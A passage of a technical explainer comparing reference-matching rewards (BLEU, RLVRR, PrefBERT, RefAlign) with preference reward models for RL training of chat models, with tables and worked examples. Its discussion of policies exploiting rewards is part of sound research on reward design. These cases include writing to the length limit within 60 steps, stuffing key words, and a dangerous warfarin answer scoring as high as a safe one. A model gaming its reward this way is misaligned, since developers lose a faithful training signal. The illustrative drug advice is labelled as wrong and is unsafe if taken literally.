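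Like BLEU and ROUGE, these rewards depend on one particular wording. Suppose careful reasoning leads the policy toward "avoid combining warfarin and ibuprofen", while the reference is "do not take ibuprofen with warfarin". The policy gives "do" a probability of only 0.05, but gives "not" 0.99 after "do". Careless reasoning leads the policy toward "do take ibuprofen with warfarin", with 0.80 for "do" and 0.30 for "not". If the other four words get 0.95 in both cases, all three rewards favor the careless reasoning, because the unexpected first word reduces them more than the doubt about "not" does. The mean token probability is 0.82 for the careless reasoning and 0.81 for the careful reasoning, and the log-probabilities are −1.6 and −3.2.

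The log-probability can at least give the decisive word more weight than the rest. If the careless reasoning lowers the probability of "not" to 0.001, the reference's log-probability drops to −7.3 and the careful reasoning scores clearly higher. The penalty is just as large in a 200-word reference, where the mean token probability would fall by less than 0.002.

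## When does matching references work as well as a preference reward?

In 2025, Chang and colleagues trained chat models with BLEU as the only reward, and the models scored almost as well as others trained on a preference reward model. This was surprising because overlap rewards had failed so often before. But *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, the RLVRR paper, reports that the same reward did worse than ordinary SFT. Both teams used Qwen2.5 7B and the same LLM judge, so their results can be compared in some detail.

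### BLEU and people's choices in chat

On the website Chatbot Arena, users ask two unnamed models a question and pick the better answer. Chang and colleagues took 889 of these choices, leaving out ties, and had newer models write references for the same prompts.

| Way of picking the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Take the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5 0.5B | 60.9% |
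| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

(The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, which would put it below the smaller one.) Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so BLEU with five references may be about as good as the 8-billion-parameter model.

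In one pair, the user asked for the world population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The answer the user preferred scored 0.18 and the other scored 0.10, partly because the preferred answer used the same language labels and figure, 6.1 billion, as the reference.

Gemini ranked highest among the reference writers on Chatbot Arena, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across writers, agreement fell as this length difference grew (a correlation of −0.78). Chang and colleagues suspect that the many unmatched word sequences in a long reference obscure the useful matches. The brevity penalty probably contributes too, because it makes BLEU mostly a measure of length when references are very long. Suppose one answer is 20% longer than the other and their n-gram precision is equal. Against a reference 4.5 times as long as the shorter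 answer, the penalties are $e^{-3.5} \approx 0.03$ and $e^{-2.75} \approx 0.06$, so the longer answer scores more than twice as high. Against a reference 1.6 times as long, it scores only 31% higher.

Agreement rose as Chang and colleagues added references, but the mix of models writing them also changed. Gemini and DeepSeek wrote the first two, and Claude wasn't added until the fourth. Five references beat a single Claude reference by at most 2 points.

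BLEU and the reward models also make different mistakes, since the average of their scores agreed with users more often than either score did alone. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics, where two equivalent expressions can look quite different.

These figures are a limited guide to training, because the two answers in each pair came from different models. GRPO compares answers from a single policy, and ROUGE did no better than chance at comparing answers from Stiennon and colleagues' best model. The answers also date from 2023 or earlier, while the references came from much stronger models.

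### Training with BLEU as the reward

Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from Tulu 3, a public data set for instruction tuning. People wrote 45% of the references, and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. Chang and colleagues ran each base model on every prompt and kept the 5,000 prompts where its answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They then trained the model on these for one pass with GRPO, sampling eight answers per prompt.

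The table shows average scores on four chat benchmarks, all graded by GPT-4.1-mini. The pretrained Llama was too weak to start from, so it first went through SFT on the full 50,000 prompts.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
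| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Compared with the reward model, BLEU did nearly as well on the larger Qwen model, slightly better on Llama, and 2.4 points worse on the smaller Qwen model. It also beat one pass of SFT on both Qwen models. But one pass of SFT takes only about 156 updates, while GRPO makes 1,250 because it generates eight answers per prompt. When Chang and colleagues gave SFT the same number of updates, it beat BLEU on both Qwen models. They note that no comparison between SFT and GRPO is entirely fair, but a developer who already has the references could apparently get most of this benefit from longer SFT.

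Results with BLEU also depended heavily on the choice of prompts. In smaller runs on Qwen2.5 7B with 1,000 prompts each, the average was 45.3 with the hardest prompts, 40.7 with random ones and 33.4 with the easiest. That last score is below the base model's 34.3, although the paper says that BLEU training improved on the base model in every case. The reward model's result barely changed when it selected its own 5,000 hardest prompts.

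A low initial BLEU score often means the base model has failed obviously. In one printed example, it answers a request for bioenergy headlines with a programming exercise and some Korean text. Almost any relevant answer would share more words with the reference, so BLEU gives a clear signal. On easy prompts, the answers are already similar to the reference, and small differences in wording determine which answer GRPO reinforces.

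Changing the reference writer had a large effect too:

| Reward, with the 1,000 hardest prompts | Average score |
|---|---|
| BLEU, original Tulu 3 references | 45.3 |
| BLEU, five references per prompt | 44.2 |
| Reward model | 44.1 |
| BLEU, references by o4-mini | 42.9 |
| BLEU, references by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| BLEU, references by Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 |
| BLEU, references by DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
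| BLEU, references by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Training with Gemini's references achieved almost nothing. They averaged 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512 during training, so it could rarely avoid the brevity penalty. It may have scored highest by writing until it reached the limit. Across five writers, the training result correlated only weakly (0.34) with how well a writer's references had agreed with users in the earlier test.

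BERTScore with five references also reached 44.2, so the result doesn't depend on using BLEU. A fast implementation of BLEU scores an answer about 48 times as quickly as the 8-billion-parameter reward model, but this has little effect on total training time because generating the answers takes much longer than scoring them. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, a training step took only about 8% longer with a reward model than with BLEU. The larger saving comes from not having to collect preference data.

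### Facts, human ratings and "Certainly!"

An LLM judge might rate these answers highly only because of their style, so Chang and colleagues also checked their facts. A program called VeriScore extracted the claims from each answer and looked for support in web search results. Its score combines the share of claims that are supported with a measure of whether the answer makes enough supported claims.

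| Test | SFT | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (short factual questions) | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact (detailed answers) | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians (history questions) | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The BLEU-trained model also had the highest share of supported claims on all three tests. On FreshQA, 63.9% of its claims had support, compared with 56.0% for the model trained with the reward model. One possible reason is that an invented name or date rarely matches anything in the reference.

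VeriScore makes mistakes of its own. When asked about the oldest living person, all three models named Kane Tanaka, who died in 2022, and each gave a different wrong birthday. VeriScore accepted the BLEU-trained model's claim that Tanaka is the oldest living person, but rejected its claim that Tanaka was still alive in October 2023.

Chang and colleagues also had two of their co-authors compare 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. Neither had helped set up the task or seen any of the models' output before. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good 67.5% of the time, and the other 52.5%.

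These percentages count every tie in BLEU's favor, so they imply that the reward-trained model won 96 of the 240 judgments. Both annotators had a clear preference on only 63 pairs, so at least 57 judgments were ties, which leaves the BLEU-trained model with at most 87 wins. The reward-trained model had a slight lead, but the result is close enough to support the claim that the two are about equally good.

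BLEU training also had an odd side effect. The larger Qwen model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the smaller one 52%, although fewer than 1% of the references contain the word. Training on the reward model produced "Sure!" instead, in 35% and 71% of answers. BLEU can't have taught this habit directly, and Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency from pretraining. One unmatched word costs very little in a long answer, so BLEU does little to prevent it. (The annotators didn't see these openings, because Chang and colleagues removed them.)

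### Rewarding key words and layout

Where BLEU counts every word of the reference, RLVRR counts only those that a language model picks out as important, about 15% of the text. Its developers prepare the reward before training in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes the references, three for each prompt.
2. It reads the prompt and lists the key points that a good answer must address.
3. For each key point, it extracts key words or two-word phrases from the reference.
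4. It writes three to six short programs that check the style of an answer, such as its length, number of paragraphs or use of bullet points. Each program gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

During training, ordinary code finds the key words in the policy's answer and compares their order with the order in the reference. For key point $m$, let $K^m_{y^*}$ be the sequence of key words in the reference and $K^m_y$ the sequence found in the answer. The content reward averages over the $M$ key points:

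$$r_c = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence of } K^m_{y^*} \text{ and } K^m_y}{\max\big(|K^m_{y^*}|,\ |K^m_y|\big)}$$

When there are several references, each key point gets its highest score across them. The style reward is the total weight of the checks the answer passes, and the final reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

Suppose the reference is "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin. Together they can cause bleeding." The key words might be "not take", "ibuprofen" and "warfarin" for the advice, and "bleeding" for the reason.

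| Answer | Advice | Reason | Content reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do take ibuprofen with warfarin. | 2/3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Avoid combining ibuprofen and warfarin, which can cause bleeding. | 2/3 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Do take ibuprofen with warfarin. Bleeding is unlikely. | 2/3 | 1 | 0.83 |
| ibuprofen warfarin ibuprofen warfarin ibuprofen warfarin bleeding | 2/6 | 1 | 0.67 |

The safe paraphrase now scores higher than the short dangerous answer, a pair that BLEU ranked incorrectly. But a dangerous answer that mentions bleeding scores just as high as the safe one, because the reward doesn't depend on what the answer says about bleeding. The last row shows how the denominator discourages repetition.

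RLVRR needed this protection. Without it, when the reward was simply the share of key words present, the policy wrote very long answers to include as many as possible. The 3-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 it reached with no content reward.

These are the main results, averaged over five benchmarks of chat and instruction following. Here Llama started from its official instruction-tuned version.

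| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 9.6 | 40.9 |
| Random reward | 12.6 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| BLEU reward | 31.6 | 23.8 | 39.4 |
| SFT, 10,000 references | 36.3 | 26.7 | 43.1 |
| Reward model | 37.3 | 28.8 | 44.3 |
| SFT, 100,000 references | 38.5 | 30.5 | 44.8 |
| RLVRR | 39.8 | 31.1 | 46.3 |

RLVRR beat the reward model by 2 to 2.5 points. It also beat SFT on ten times as many prompts. BLEU did worse than SFT in every comparison and made Llama slightly worse than before training.

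RLVRR's lead over BLEU comes partly from its choice of key words. When its developers replaced the key words with a random 15% of the reference's words, excluding common words such as "the", the smaller Qwen model still scored 27.0. So the rest of the design added about 3 points over BLEU, and choosing the words well added another 4.

### Why the two studies disagree about BLEU

The two papers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model under quite different conditions:

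| | BLEUBERI | RLVRR's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,000 with the lowest initial BLEU | 10,000 chosen at random |
| Reference writers | people and several models | GPT-4o-mini |
| SFT used for comparison | one pass | three passes, at four times the learning rate |
| Learning rate for GRPO | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 |
| Longest answer in training | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Grader | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini, and fixed rules for some tasks |
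| BLEU's lead over SFT | +4.6 | −4.7 |
| BLEU's lead over the reward model | −1.3 | −5.7 |

The studies disagree much less about SFT when it trains for longer, because it then beats BLEU by 1.2 points in the first study too. The choice of prompts could explain much of the remaining gap. Switching from hard prompts to random ones lowered the results of BLEU training by 4.6 points in Chang and colleagues' smaller runs, and the RLVRR comparison used random prompts.

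The averages in the two papers aren't on the same scale, partly because RLVRR's developers average a 10-point score with percentages. But both papers include the first version of Arena-Hard, with the same judge and the same opponent model. They also report almost identical scores for Qwen's official chat model, so these figures should be comparable:

| Qwen2.5 7B on Arena-Hard | BLEUBERI | RLVRR's comparison |
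|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.2 | 8.9 |
| SFT | 22.1 (31.4 with 1,250 steps) | 53.2 |
| BLEU reward | 29.3 | 44.1 |
| Reward model | 29.8 | 53.5 |
| Qwen's official chat model | 37.9 | 37.1 |

BLEU scored 44.1 in the study where it lost, well above its 29.3 in the study that made it look promising. It lost because SFT and the reward model improved even more. GPT-4o-mini's references may have helped SFT in particular, because their consistent style is easy to imitate. The reward model never saw those references, so its gain must have other causes, such as the longer answer limit or a newer reward model.

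The studies also seem to differ on factual accuracy. In the RLVRR paper's one printed comparison, a user asks whether Facebook changed its name. The SFT model correctly answers that it became Meta, while the models trained on BLEU and on the reward model both answer that it didn't. This single example can't outweigh the VeriScore results on 400 questions, but neither study tests whether BLEU training remains good for accuracy when the prompts are random.

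### A small scorer trained on ratings

A developer can also train a network to compare an answer with the reference, instead of choosing better words to count. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this with PrefBERT, a learned metric like BLEURT. It has only 150 million parameters, and they trained it on about 19,000 examples, each consisting of a reference, an answer and a quality rating from 1 to 5. Given a reference and an answer, PrefBERT predicts the rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

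Li and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5 3B Instruct with GRPO on a mix of Reddit questions, general instructions and longer writing tasks. They compared it with ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a 3-billion-parameter preference reward model. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and four of the paper's authors rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Average words |
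|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| SFT | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Preference reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

GPT-4 rated the last two models equally, but people much preferred the one trained with PrefBERT. The preference reward model had rewarded length so strongly that by step 60 the policy trained on it was writing up to the 1,024-token limit. A developer who relied on an LLM judge wouldn't have noticed that the reference-based reward was better than the preference reward here.

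PrefBERT's lead over ROUGE-L in the human ratings is small. People rated 51% of its answers 4 or 5, compared with 42% for ROUGE-L. PrefBERT's overall human rating of 3.36 is lower than its rating on each of the three data sets (3.5 to 3.6), so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

The poor SFT result probably comes from the references. Many were casual Reddit answers, and the policy was already a competent chat model, so imitating them made it worse. ROUGE-L and BERTScore had the same problem, especially with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. GPT-4's rating of that model fell from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and 2.47 with BERTScore, but rose to 3.74 with PrefBERT. A scorer trained on ratings can apparently provide a better training signal from mediocre references, perhaps because it can reward some good qualities that the reference lacks.

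### References for safety and confidence

Most of these experiments reward general helpfulness. *Learning from Reference Answers* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends reference matching to refusing harmful requests and stating an honest level of confidence. In its method, RefAlign, the policy usually writes two answers to each prompt, and the reward is mainly BERTScore recall, which measures how well an answer covers the reference.

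For safety, each prompt has a helpful reference and a harmless one, which can be the same text. When they differ, the program computes an advantage for each and combines them, with four times as much weight on harmlessness:

$$A = A_{\text{helpful}} + 4\,A_{\text{harmless}}$$

Zhao and colleagues compared their model with Beaver-v3.0. Both started from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, and Beaver-v3.0 had gone through three rounds of training with a reward model for helpfulness and a separate model for harm. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare the two models' answers to 83 inappropriate questions, such as how to publish someone's personal information.

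| References for RefAlign | More harmless than Beaver | Tie | Less harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers from Beaver's public data set | 14% | 11% | 75% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 23% | 29% |

The better references turned a clear loss into a win. Some of the original references were very poor. In one example, a user asks for their bank balance, and the answer labeled both better and safer is an invented sum, $105.39.

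The win is less certain than it looks, because it comes from only 83 questions and the result was roughly even when four answers were sampled instead of two. On about 3,000 other prompts, Beaver's own harm model rated RefAlign slightly more harmful than Beaver (−4.2 against −4.9, where lower is safer). That rating is biased toward Beaver, which was trained using the same kind of score. RefAlign also learned from Llama to refuse with "I cannot", which the helpfulness model scored poorly.

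For confidence, the policy states a number from 0 to 1 with each answer. The extra reward for answer $i$ compares it with the other answers to the same prompt:

$$R_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} (c_i - c_j)(R_i - R_j)$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers, $c$ is the stated confidence and $R$ is the similarity to the reference. Suppose two answers have similarities of 0.7 and 0.5. If the policy gives them confidences of 0.9 and 0.4, the reward for both is $(0.9 - 0.4) \times (0.7 - 0.5) = +0.10$. If the confidences are swapped, the reward is −0.10. The reward is therefore higher when the policy is more confident in the better answer.

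Zhao and colleagues measured the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. For Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the gap fell from 0.63 to 0.02, compared with 0.19 for an earlier method that uses a reward model. Results for Mistral 7B were less consistent. On ordinary factual questions, its gap grew from 0.23 to 0.25, while the earlier method reduced it to 0.03. A small gap also doesn't prove that a model states higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 35% of the time would have a gap of zero if it always stated a confidence of 0.35.

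On general chat benchmarks, RefAlign did better than SFT on the same references and about as well as established preference methods. With Mistral 7B, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 31.5%, compared with 21.0% for SFT, 26.8% for DPO and 32.1% for SimPO, a variant of DPO. With Llama 3 8B, RefAlign's rate was 38.9%, below DPO's 40.3% and SimPO's 44.7%. Zhao and colleagues took the DPO and SimPO figures from an earlier paper, so those models differed from RefAlign's in training data as well as method.

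RefAlign's answers also became longer, since recall never penalizes extra text. To correct for length, the reward is multiplied by $1 + 1/(40 + n)$ for an answer of $n$ tokens. This factor falls from 1.007 at 100 tokens to 1.002 at 400, so quadrupling the length lowers the reward by only about 0.5%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the correction has little effect.

### Other explanations for the gains

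Other researchers had found that Qwen models improved at mathematics even with random rewards, so the gains from BLEU might have had little to do with BLEU. The random-reward runs rule this out for chat, because random rewards helped slightly at best and at worst badly damaged the model, as when Llama's score fell from 40.9 to 12.7.

These studies don't show how much of the gain requires matching the reference's content. RLVRR's style checks alone raised the smaller Qwen model from 9.6 to 18.1, which is 60% of the improvement from BLEU. A pretrained model that rambles or ignores the question can improve a lot by learning the length and layout of a normal answer. None of the studies includes a model trained with a reward for length alone, which would be a useful comparison.

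Another possibility is that the judge prefers text resembling its own. In the RLVRR experiments, one OpenAI model wrote the references and another graded most of the results. If this resemblance were the main cause, OpenAI's references should have had a clear advantage in Chang and colleagues' experiments, where GPT-4.1-mini was also the judge. But o4-mini's references beat Claude's by only half a point, and the partly human Tulu 3 references did better than either. (Some Tulu 3 references came from ChatGPT and GPT-4, so this isn't a clean test.)

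The RLVRR paper also includes IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit. Training with BLEU as the reward raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 24.7% to 39.5%, compared with 42.3% for SFT, 43.2% for the reward model and 47.8% for RLVRR. A judge's taste can't explain BLEU's improvement over the untrained model or its disadvantage against the other methods. The official chat model scored 69.7%, although SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers had beaten it by 16 points on Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard's judge may well overrate the style of these answers, but the official model may also have had more practice in training at following instructions like IFEval's.

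Even with a fair judge, the results couldn't settle whether reference matching can replace preferences, because most of the references came from models that had already learned from preferences. When a policy matches an answer by Claude or GPT-4o-mini, it picks up some of those preferences indirectly. That is a cheap way to train a smaller model, but somebody else has to have collected the preference data. Zhao and colleagues say they haven't tested references written by people. Chang and colleagues came closest by using mixed references, but they didn't train on the human-written ones separately.

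The training runs were also short, with one or two passes through the data. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a policy learned to exploit a preference reward model in only 60 steps, so serious problems can appear within one pass. BLEU and BERTScore showed no problems that severe in these runs, but longer training could still expose subtler flaws. Chang and colleagues' results contain one small hint of this. When training went from 1,000 hard prompts to 5,000 prompts, the average rose from 44.1 to 45.9 with the reward model but fell from 45.3 to 44.6 with BLEU. But the additional prompts were easier, which suits BLEU less, and a difference of 0.7 points could be chance. To find out whether BLEU had stopped being useful, Chang and colleagues would have had to keep training and ask people to compare answers from different stages of the run.
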